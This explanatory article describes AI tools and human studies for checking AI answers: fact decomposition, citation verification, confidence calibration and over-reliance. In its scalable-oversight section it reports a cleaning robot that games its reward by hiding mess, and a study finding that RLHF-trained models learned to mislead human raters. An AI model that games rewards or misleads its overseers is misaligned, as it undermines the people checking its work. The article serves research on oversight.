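# How AI Assistants Help People Check Reasoning and Find Errors in AI Answers

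## What does it take to check an AI's answer?

A checking assistant is an AI system that helps a person decide whether an answer, usually one written by an AI, is right. Some assistants search for evidence, and others write critiques. A critique is a claim that a particular part of an answer is wrong, together with the reason. A critic is a model prompted or trained to write critiques. Some assistants also give a verdict, which is their own judgement of whether a claim or a whole answer is right.

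An AI's answer usually comes from a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model composes an answer by repeating that prediction, a word or part of a word at a time. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or along with it. This process doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, and a wrong answer can be just as fluent as a right one. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that 70% thought such systems make mistakes at least sometimes, and most of those who answered a question about checking said they do check. How to check an answer depends on what kind of mistake it might contain.

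### Three kinds of fault

Take an invented example. A town council asks an AI system whether a lower speed limit would make its streets safer, meaning fewer deaths and injuries, and gets this answer:

> "Another town cut its speed limit and road deaths fell from 20 to 10, so the limit halved deaths. A safe street is one where people feel secure, and residents now feel secure, so the streets are safe."

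The other town's published figures are 20 deaths before the change and 14 after, a fall of 30%. The answer's "from 20 to 10" is therefore a factual error, a statement that the evidence contradicts or does not support. Anyone who opens the right table can see the mistake without knowing anything about traffic. If the town had published no figures, the claim would still be a factual error, because nothing would support it.

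Even with the number corrected, the answer still has a logical gap, which is a step that does not follow from what came before, often because a premise is missing. Deaths fell after the limit changed, but that does not show that the change caused the fall. A bypass may have opened the same year, or the 20 deaths may have come in an unusually bad year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists this kind of gap under its Latin name, *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). Its example is a government that takes credit for falling unemployment because it had scrapped a fuel tax two quarters earlier. New machinery or foreign demand might explain the fall equally well.

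To resolve a logical gap, someone has to examine the inference. The council's answer depends on a premise the AI never wrote down, something like "nothing else happened that would explain the fall". A checker has to notice this premise, state it, and then ask whether there is any reason to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, almost all systems for assessing everyday arguments require that the premises be acceptable and that the conclusion follow from them. Many divide the second requirement into relevance (the premises give some support) and sufficiency (they give enough). The fall from 20 to 14 is relevant to whether the limit works but isn't sufficient to show that it does. The same article describes a rule of charity for unstated premises, under which the checker supplies the weakest one that would connect the argument. This keeps the checker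 from criticizing the AI for assuming that lower limits always save lives, which is a stronger premise than the argument needs.

The second sentence of the answer has a different fault. The council asked about deaths and injuries, but by the end "safe" means feeling secure. This is conceptual confusion, a fault in the terms of an argument, such as a word that changes meaning or a definition that does not fit its cases. Philosophers call the change of meaning equivocation. A standard example is the argument that death is the end of life and happiness is the end of life, so happiness is death. The fault in the council's answer is easy to miss because a survey might well confirm that residents feel secure, and the conclusion does follow if the reader accepts the definition. Someone who checked only the facts and the logic could accept the whole sentence. Trying the definition on cases shows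 that it fails. A street where everyone feels secure but cars regularly hit children is not safe in the sense the council asked about, and a street that frightens pedestrians may have gone years without an injury.

No amount of extra data would fix this, as an old puzzle shows. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* retells William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. The onlookers agree about every movement but still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on whether "going round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, or being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once the onlookers separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about. Two councillors could be stuck in the same way if one is counting injuries and the other is thinking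 of whether parents let their children walk to school. Both questions are reasonable, but hospital records bear on the first and a survey on the second.

A blunter method, which the online forum LessWrong calls *Rationalist Taboo*, is to ban the word and all its synonyms so that people have to say what they mean. Without "safe", the AI's second sentence becomes the claim that residents feel secure and therefore feel secure. But the word can't always be avoided. Chalmers points out that in law and contracts, a lot may depend on what a term covers. If a statute requires the council to keep its roads "safe", the council has to decide what that means.

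These faults can overlap. An equivocation also breaks the inference, so it could be classed as a logical gap. Sorting faults by what would settle them is still useful because the checker then knows whether to look for a source, examine a step or separate the meanings of a word.

### What the assistant has to do

To be of use to the council, a checking assistant would need to do the following:

1. Split the answer into checkable parts. The two sentences contain at least six claims, among them that the limit caused the fall and that feeling secure is what makes a street safe.
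2. Find evidence for or against the factual parts.
3. Test each step, and write out any premise it needs.
4. Test the terms, by trying definitions on cases and watching for words that shift.
5. Rank the problems by importance.
6. State its uncertainty, including what it could not check.
7. Leave the user able to decide.

Existing tools cover parts of this list. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Google DeepMind to break a sentence into its factual claims, search the web, select quotations, use them to reason about each claim, and rate the claims and then the sentence. To estimate the model's confidence in its rating of a sentence, they ran it 50 times, discarded badly formatted results, and calculated the share of the remaining ratings that matched the majority.

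Checking an AI's answer requires evidence from outside the model that wrote it. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes a lawyer who filed a legal motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. ChatGPT said they were, and the judge fined the lawyer.

Ranking matters because almost any answer has something wrong with it. One way to do it comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, who had people rate critiques of philosophical and political arguments. Their scale separates centrality (how much the attacked point matters to the position) from strength (how well the attack succeeds), each from 0 to 1, and they multiply the two when scoring models, since raters do not always agree on which of them a weakness belongs under. Suppose one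 critique of the council's answer is that it never names the other town. That is undeniable and barely matters: strength 1, centrality 0.1, product 0.1. The critique that other causes could explain the fall might get 0.9 on both, for a product of 0.81, and should come first. (The ratings here are invented.)

The last function is the easiest to neglect. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which introduced some of the first models trained as critics, lists helping people understand what is going on and answering their questions among the things assistants should do, along with pointing out flaws. A councillor who has read three critiques of the AI's answer might conclude that lower speed limits do not work. That would be a new mistake, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The councillor should instead conclude that one town saw a 30% fall for reasons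 nobody has yet established, and that how residents feel is a separate matter.

### Finding errors and improving judgement

Two standard measures show how well a checker finds errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. If an assistant reports four problems in the council's answer, and only the wrong death count and the shift in "safe" are real, its recall is 67% (two of the three real errors) and its precision is 50% (two of its four reports). The other two reports are false alarms, which researchers also call hallucinated problems when they occur in a critique. A checker can usually raise its recall by reporting everything that looks faintly suspicious, but its precision then tends to fall. Testers must know where the errors are to compute recall, so they often use planted errors, which they put into an answer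 on purpose.

Neither number measures how people use the tool, so researchers also look at reliance. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have done alone, while under-reliance means not following it when it is right. Jain and colleagues measured both by splitting their results according to whether the assistant's own rating was correct. Where it was wrong, they compared people who had seen its output with people who had worked unaided, because someone who would have made the same mistake alone has not over-relied on it.

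An improvement in average accuracy can hide worse performance on the questions the AI gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by an AI. In one condition, a model divided each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Panels of three people scored 62.5% without this help and 64.5% with it. But on the questions the model got wrong on its own, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not prove that the assistance caused the change. Still, over-reliance would produce this pattern, which is a concern for anyone who employs people to catch the AI's mistakes.

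### Paid raters and everyday users

Two research fields arrived at this problem separately. One is AI safety, where "scalable oversight" means research on helping people judge the work of AI systems that may know more than they do. The term dates from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which treated the problem mainly as a shortage of human time. In the paper's example, the training of an office-cleaning robot would ideally reward whatever a user would approve of after hours of careful inspection. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the developers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt, and the robot can score well by hiding the mess under the rug.

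Developers train language models using human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rated highly. OpenAI's researchers warned that if the raters miss certain errors, a model may learn to give answers that look good but contain those errors. People may lack the ability to check answers, as well as the time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It also shows how to study the problem before such systems exist, by choosing tasks where a model beats ordinary people but not experts, and testing whether the ordinary people can get reliable answers from the model. In the paper's trial, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored about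 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided, but the trial had only eight participants.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability widens, so Google DeepMind's plans use AI to help with oversight. They prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight" because "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of cases. So far this remains mostly research, with no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

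The other field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software. Gordon and colleagues at Microsoft Research coined "co-audit" for any tool-assisted way of checking AI output, whether or not the tool uses AI. One of their examples is ColDeco, which helps people check an AI-generated spreadsheet column. It breaks the calculation into intermediate columns with plain-language descriptions, and groups rows that behave alike so that unusual ones are easier to spot.

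Researchers in both fields want a person to catch the AI's errors, but they have different people in mind. In scalable oversight, these are mostly paid raters, whose judgements the developer uses to train or test models. Each rater gets a fixed question, and the developer can pool several raters' answers. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. The developer can also send raters only the cases where the AI's confidence is low.

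Co-audit is for people who check an AI's answer as part of their own work. Gordon and colleagues describe a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, gets a response and audits it. The user may find that the answer is fine, that it contains a mistake, or that they asked for the wrong thing. Raters rarely face the last case. Users also aren't paid for the time they spend checking, so Gordon and colleagues want co-audit tools to save at least as much time within a week as they take to use. Jain and colleagues argue that oversight is fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction and that the two fields should work together, but a display that helps a pool of paid raters may do little for one person checking a spreadsheet on a deadline.

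## Which errors do people miss when they check alone?

How much a checking assistant helps depends on what its user would have caught anyway. In Kelley and colleagues' May 2025 survey, 890 people gave a valid answer to the open question about checking. Of these, 75% said they check at least some of the time, including 13% who said they always do. About a quarter said they compare the output with other sources, often through a search engine. A few compare several AI tools or ask someone who knows the subject. People who rarely or never check said that they use AI only for unimportant things, that they have come to trust it, or that checking would use up the time they wanted to save.

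Respondents also highlighted the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. In one notice, people who liked "Verify the results" outnumbered those who disliked it by about four to one, compared with only 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Kelley and colleagues think this is because most people already know that AI makes mistakes and want to be told what to do about them. Some respondents asked for quick ways to check. But a warning can work even if people don't like it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's biases.

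A survey like this records what people say they do, and someone who checks every answer may still miss most of the errors. About 11% of the respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who rely on suspicion may skip the check when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. AI answers rarely look suspicious, and *Plausibility as Failure* reports that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from people evaluating the answers.

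### Missing steps

To measure what people catch, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI reasoning and showed it to 800 crowd workers, one piece each. Every worker saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's chain of thought about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started from clean chains, which they had checked for errors, and altered most of them in one of these ways:

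- **Omission:** they deleted a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- **Contradiction:** they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- **Hallucination:** they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

An omission leaves a logical gap, and a hallucination of this sort is a factual error. The workers then answered the yes-or-no question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" The verdict was right for half of the chains, based on the labels in the benchmark that supplied the scenes.

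| Reasoning shown | Said there was an error | Increase over clean chains | Said so when the verdict was right | Said so when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 23.9 points | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50.8 points | 51% | 78% |

The 15.5% for clean chains is the false-alarm rate. Presumably a similar share of the people shown a chain with a missing step would have said "yes" whether or not they noticed the omission. Subtracting that share leaves about 24 percentage points, so deleting a crucial step led fewer than one in four additional people to report a problem. The other two kinds of error increased reports by more than twice as much.

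Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to work out what should have been there. For example, the council's answer about speed limits leaves out the premise that no other change explains the fall in deaths, and nothing in the wording draws attention to the gap. Park and colleagues add that some people may have found the deleted step too obvious to need stating. Filling in obvious steps is often sensible, and some of these misses may be harmless, but a reader who fills in a premise without noticing won't check whether it is true.

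Readers who know the subject well seem to miss different errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge AI answers about papers the scientists had written. These experts readily noticed incomplete answers. One saw that an answer about the testing of a microphone array left out the main test. They tended to overlook subtle hallucinations and faulty citations, and a list of error types appeared to help them find these. The evidence is thin, since only ten scientists tried the list and the researchers analysed the results qualitatively. It makes sense that scientists would notice gaps in an account of their own work, but most people who ask an AI a question don't know what a complete answer would contain.

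An assistant could make up for this only if it is better at finding omissions than its user. Park and colleagues gave the same chains to six models, which detected 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the hallucinations. The gap was wider in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), in which models reviewed answer keys that researchers had altered by either adding two wrong answers or removing two right ones. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong additions and only 10% to 15% of the removals. They worked alone and without extra information, and the paper says that better-equipped reviewers might narrow the gap.

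How well models detect omissions depends heavily on the prompt. In tests by Park and colleagues, detection rose from 31% with a generic question to 79% with a description of the error types, while false alarms on error-free chains stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. Subtracting false alarms from detection, as before, gives 40 points for this prompt and 59 for the one describing the error types. Telling a model to look for missing steps can therefore help it find more of them but make it worse at distinguishing flawed arguments from sound ones. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

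Omissions also seem to be common. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the errors in unaltered reasoning from the same six models, and omissions were the most frequent kind. Human annotators agreed with 92% of the classifications they reviewed.

The 39.4% rate for noticing missing steps comes from moral scenes, which Park and colleagues chose as a hard case because readers have no outside source that settles the answer and their own moral intuitions get in the way. People checking a calculation or a summary might do better, so the figure is not a general rate. The participants were also crowd workers who had no stake in the verdict. The yes/no question is crude, since a worker who answered "yes" may have had some other supposed flaw in mind. On the other hand, workers knew from the question that there might be an error, and ordinary users get no such hint.

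### Agreeing with the answer

The last two columns of the table show that only 4% of people reported an error in clean reasoning when the verdict was right, compared with 27% when it was wrong. Some of those complaints may have been fair, because the benchmark's labels record its annotators' opinions and people can reasonably disagree about moral questions. But many people probably disliked the conclusion and inferred that the reasoning was wrong.

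People also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who gave higher ratings were less likely to report an error, with correlations of −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust. This doesn't show which came first. People who agree with a verdict may read the reasoning less carefully, or people who find an error may stop agreeing.

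People who missed a planted error trusted the AI almost as much as people who saw a chain with no errors. Their average trust ratings were 3.12 and 3.23, compared with 1.99 for people who reported an error. People were most likely to miss an error and still give a high rating (5 or more for agreement or trust) when the error was an omission. This happened in 27.5% of omission cases, about twice the rate for other errors. A user who trusts an answer after missing its error has no reason to seek help, so an assistant that waits to be asked will miss many of the cases where help is needed.

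Tone also had an effect, and the cause is clearer here because Park and colleagues assigned tone at random. They reworded the chains with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", with neutral phrases, or with confident ones such as "definitely" and "without doubt". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages seem to include chains without errors (the flawed ones alone would average about 58%), so part of the drop could be a fall in false alarms. However, the effect was largest for omissions. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56 for hedged chains and 2.70 for the other two. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors, but it didn't make them say they trusted the system more, so asking users how much they trust an answer wouldn't reveal the problem. An assistant's own explanations might affect its users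 in the same way.

Training may also make wrong answers more convincing, as OpenAI's researchers warned. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval. In one question-answering test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found that the training had cut off most of the text needed to answer the questions. When they fixed this and other problems in a related set-up, training made the model more accurate. They did not repeat the human study, and they still consider the general risk plausible.

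### Failing to correct what is in plain sight

A checker has to find the AI's error and then overrule the AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list saying which answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. The others saw an exercise with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that the grade came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI. The teachers then gave their own grade.

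The answers were already marked, so the teachers could work out the fair grade with simple arithmetic. The proposed grade was 3 points away from the fair one, and the teachers' own grades were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points away on average. They corrected roughly half of an error that was easy to see, regardless of who had supposedly made it.

The AI label increased error only when the grade was too harsh. The average distance from the fair grade was then about 1.6 points under the AI label and 1.4 under the colleague label. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers; the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, they found no reliable difference between the labels. The results suggest that experts find a severe AI harder to overrule than a severe colleague, not that they defer to AI in general. This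 matters when an AI is used to criticize work.

It is less certain why teachers let the harsh grade stand. Goulas and colleagues argue that they did so when they saw the AI as competent and responsible for its decision. But the teachers gave those ratings after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. But the differences between these groups are uncertain, and nothing here suggests that being comfortable with technology protects people. Real grading would also be harder, because teachers wouldn't have a list of which answers are right.

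In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to find errors for themselves. The workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that the researchers had chosen but attributed to an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. It was between 66% and 68%, not much better than the 57% someone would get by rejecting every figure.

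People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of miswritten figures, such as ones with confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts, such as that a figure must cover the whole company. These errors are the closest any of these experiments comes to conceptual confusion, because the number does appear in the table but doesn't fit the definition. The 31% seems to rest on a single table, so the exact figure means little. In a second table, the AI's figure was right, but seeing that required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

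Trying harder doesn't seem to help. People spent an average of 55 seconds on the tables they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, but it was only £0.75. Beck and colleagues also required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. No group read the tables without an AI suggestion, so there is no way to tell how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

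Participants' attitudes toward AI did predict their performance. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI rejected more of its figures, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes, so making someone more sceptical might not make them a better checker. The participants who had not taken the attitude survey, more than half of the total, performed much like those who were keen on AI. Developers usually recruit raters without asking about their views, so they may be getting people who miss more of the AI's errors.

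## How does an assistant check a factual claim?

An assistant can compare an AI's answer with outside sources for users who don't do so themselves. Most fact-checking systems use a method that researchers call decompose-then-verify. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes how one model splits each sentence into small claims, a second model compares every claim with retrieved evidence and labels it, and the system combines the labels into a judgement of the whole. Jain and colleagues built a more detailed version at Google DeepMind. We can follow its steps using the council's sentence: "Another town cut its speed limit and road deaths fell from 20 to 10, so the limit halved deaths."

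### From sentence to verdict

The checker first splits the sentence into single claims. This one has three: another town cut its speed limit, its road deaths fell from 20 to 10, and the limit halved deaths. If the checker misses the second claim, no later step can catch the wrong number in it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports how often claims are missed in this way. The researchers used a model to split 100 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, and two annotators compared the claims with the original text. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts, so its recall was 83%. More than half of the summaries had lost at least one fact.

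Many systems then rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. "Road deaths fell from 20 to 10" is a poor search query because it has no place or date. The council's answer never names the town, but if an earlier message mentioned a town called Millbrook, the claim becomes "Road deaths in Millbrook fell from 20 in the year before the town cut its speed limit to 10 in the year after." An assistant that saw only the original sentence might find a different town where deaths did fall from 20 to 10, and confirm the claim. Half of the 24 faulty claims in Xu and colleagues' sample didn't make sense without the surrounding text.

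Splitting and rewriting introduce mistakes, so some researchers do less of both. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a checker that divides a sentence more finely only when the sentence is complex enough to need it.

In the next step, Jain and colleagues' model sends a query to a search engine and gets about five results, each with a short extract from the web page. They trained it to keep searching until it has enough evidence to rate every claim. For Millbrook, the results might include a campaign group's page announcing that deaths had halved, and the town's table, which lists 20 deaths and then 14. If the assistant relies on the campaign page, it will confirm the error. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites a study in which 71% to 86% of the sources that AI assistants cited were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In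 another study it cites, detection software labelled about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, but an assistant could check one model's error against a page that another model wrote.

The model then selects quotations, and a program can confirm that each one appears word for word in the search results. This rules out invented quotations, but a real quotation may still not support the claim. For example, "Millbrook's roads have felt much safer since the change" is on topic but gives no information about the number of deaths. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that AI research agents often accept such evidence when used as fact-checkers. One agent accepted 99% of the supported sentences, but a third of all the sentences it accepted were unsupported.

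The town's table lists 14 deaths, not 10, so it contradicts the claim. Other cases need more care. If a September news story reported 10 deaths "so far this year", the number would match even though the claim was wrong. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, instructs its checker to preserve dates, scales and denominators and not to infer missing premises.

Finally, the checker rates each claim and then the sentence. Jain and colleagues count a sentence as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate, so the council's sentence fails. If a checker rates each claim correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 77% chance of rating five claims correctly (0.95⁵). Under this rule, it would reject almost a quarter of the sentences that contain five true claims. The user needs to see the rating of each claim, because the overall verdict does not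 show where the problem is. In the council's sentence, the number 10 is wrong, and the table does not show whether the limit caused the fall.

### False, unsupported and disputed

A claim can fail a check in different ways. It is false if reliable evidence contradicts it, as the Millbrook table does. It is unsupported if the search finds nothing that settles it, as would happen if Millbrook had published no figures. It is disputed if reliable sources disagree. The police might count 10 deaths and the hospital 14, because the hospital includes people who died weeks after a crash.

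Xu and colleagues give real examples of AI Overviews making claims that the cited pages didn't support. One described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited pages described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit. Another listed AXS as a place to buy Coachella tickets, which may well be true, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

A checker can easily treat a claim as false when it has merely found no evidence for it, especially if it sees only short extracts from web pages. Huang and colleagues found that checkers of this type often default to "unsupported" when a search fails, even if the evidence exists further down the page. The distinction matters to the user because the council should correct a false number, but someone should call Millbrook about an unsupported one.

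Most test scores don't show whether a checker can make this distinction, because researchers merge the labels. Huang and colleagues combine contradicted and inconclusive sentences into one category. Jain and colleagues' model could choose among four labels, but its overall rating in their test was always either "accurate" or "inaccurate". *GANDR* (2026) reports a test that kept four labels separate, in which a checker of legal citations chose the same label as two law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time. The checker and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but disagreed about what was wrong.

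### Confidence from repeated runs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same checker can reach different verdicts on the same claim. Jain and colleagues run the checker 50 times, take the most common verdict, and use its share of the runs as a confidence score. If 31 runs rate the Millbrook claim inaccurate and 19 rate it accurate, the verdict is "inaccurate" with a confidence of 31/50, or 0.62. In practice they count only the runs that pass the format check, about 33 per sentence on average. With only two possible verdicts, the score can't fall below 0.5.

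The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the checker is right. About 62% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.62 should be correct. Jain and colleagues' checker came fairly close. Its confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 of 1,918 sentences, and it was right on about 60.5% of those. It was right on 87.7% of the whole set, which implies about 92% of the remaining sentences. A low score was therefore a good reason to ask a person. But the sentences all came from answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024, and the checker may be less well calibrated on legal or medical questions.

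Many models are badly calibrated. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked 12 language models whether references to scientific papers were correct and measured each model's calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. They regard an error below 0.05 as excellent and one above 0.2 as unreliable. Eight of the 12 models had errors above 0.2.

All 50 of 50 runs can make the same error, because they come from the same model. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Too Consistent to Detect* by asking models trivia and science questions. When a model gave a wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. They then tested a detector that looks for variation among answers. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, it scored 0.82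 to 0.92 on errors where the answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Larger models made fewer errors of the first kind, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The models tested were fairly small by current standards and answered without searching.

Searching helps because it brings in evidence from outside the model, but it can also lead repeated runs to agree on the same error. If the campaign group's page is always the top result for Millbrook, the assistant may read it in every run and wrongly confirm that deaths halved.

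Asking a different model is another way to catch errors that one model repeats consistently. In Tan and colleagues' study, a second model consistently repeated the first model's errors on only 9.6% of the questions where the first had made self-consistent errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has several models from different developers solve a problem separately and takes the most common answer. The paper finds that this method is limited by the share of errors the models have in common, which was close to zero in mathematics but not in science. A panel would also be little help if all its members read the same misleading page.

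### Checking citations

If the AI had cited Millbrook's annual road report for its figures, a checker would also need to find out whether the report exists, whether it contains those figures, and whether the answer represents it fairly.

These questions are separate from whether the claim is true. If the AI had written "from 20 to 14" and linked to a page about parking fines, the claim would be right and the citation wrong. The instructions in *CompareDR* therefore require one verdict on the citation, based only on the cited source, and another on whether the claim is true, based on all the evidence. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 health questions and found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported a summary and how accurate the summary was by doctors' criteria.

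**Does the source exist?** Models invent far more sources when they cite from memory than when they search. *MagTrace* (2026) tested this on research into magnetic materials, using a score for whether cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. A model working from memory scored 0.43, while two systems that searched scored 0.81 and 0.87. For a quarter of the checkable findings the model gave from memory, none of the titles it cited could be found in the literature databases.

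Checkers can detect most false references, but some also reject many real ones. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both caught 91% of the false or altered references, but Claude also flagged 15% of the correct ones and DeepSeek flagged 70%. Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 84% to 97%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. Kim and colleagues found that models with database access tend to flag a reference as soon as one lookup finds no match, although no database lists every paper. Most of the models working from memory made a similar mistake, flagging too many papers published after their training data ended.

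A high accuracy score can be misleading if almost all the references are real. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the judge model classified 96% of the citations correctly in a first check, but a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. On a harder sample, the judge model scored 72%, and always answering "real" would have scored 55%.

**Does the source support the claim?** A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that it does. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers in answers to open biomedical questions and found that 37% fully supported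 the claim and 47% supported part of it.

| Study | Answers checked | Share with support |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews for trending searches, March–April 2026 | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews for health questions, September 2026 | 57% of cited statements |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports by 11 leading commercial models | 39–77% of claims, depending on the model |
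| *OpenBioRQ* | Biomedical answers by three models | 37% of citations fully, 47% partly |

The top two rows report 89% and 57% for the same Google product, but the studies used different questions. About half of the trending searches were about sport, while the health questions were longer and often complex. The method also matters. Xu and colleagues compared each small claim with every page that the summary cited, and they accepted indirect support. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with only the pages attached to it. If a page supports only half of a statement, the statement counts as a failure when checked whole, but as one supported claim and one unsupported claim when split.

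Onweller and colleagues' method is also strict in that it applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. This is unlikely to explain why the share of supported claims fell as they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. The share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. A long list of references is therefore no reason to check a report less carefully.

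All of these figures depend on automatic judges, which vary in quality. Xu and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 98 of 100 claims, but the annotators worked from the pages that the judge had matched to each claim, so both may have missed support on other pages. Agnoli and colleagues' judge agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. It was stricter than the humans in 16 of the 19 disagreements, and the 57% in the table includes a correction for its errors. The judge in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) was more lenient than the researchers. They agreed with it only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and in 85% of the disagreements it had accepted a claim that they rejected. Users would want to know whether an assistant is lenient, and so leaves errors in place, or strict, and so sends them to check claims that are fine.

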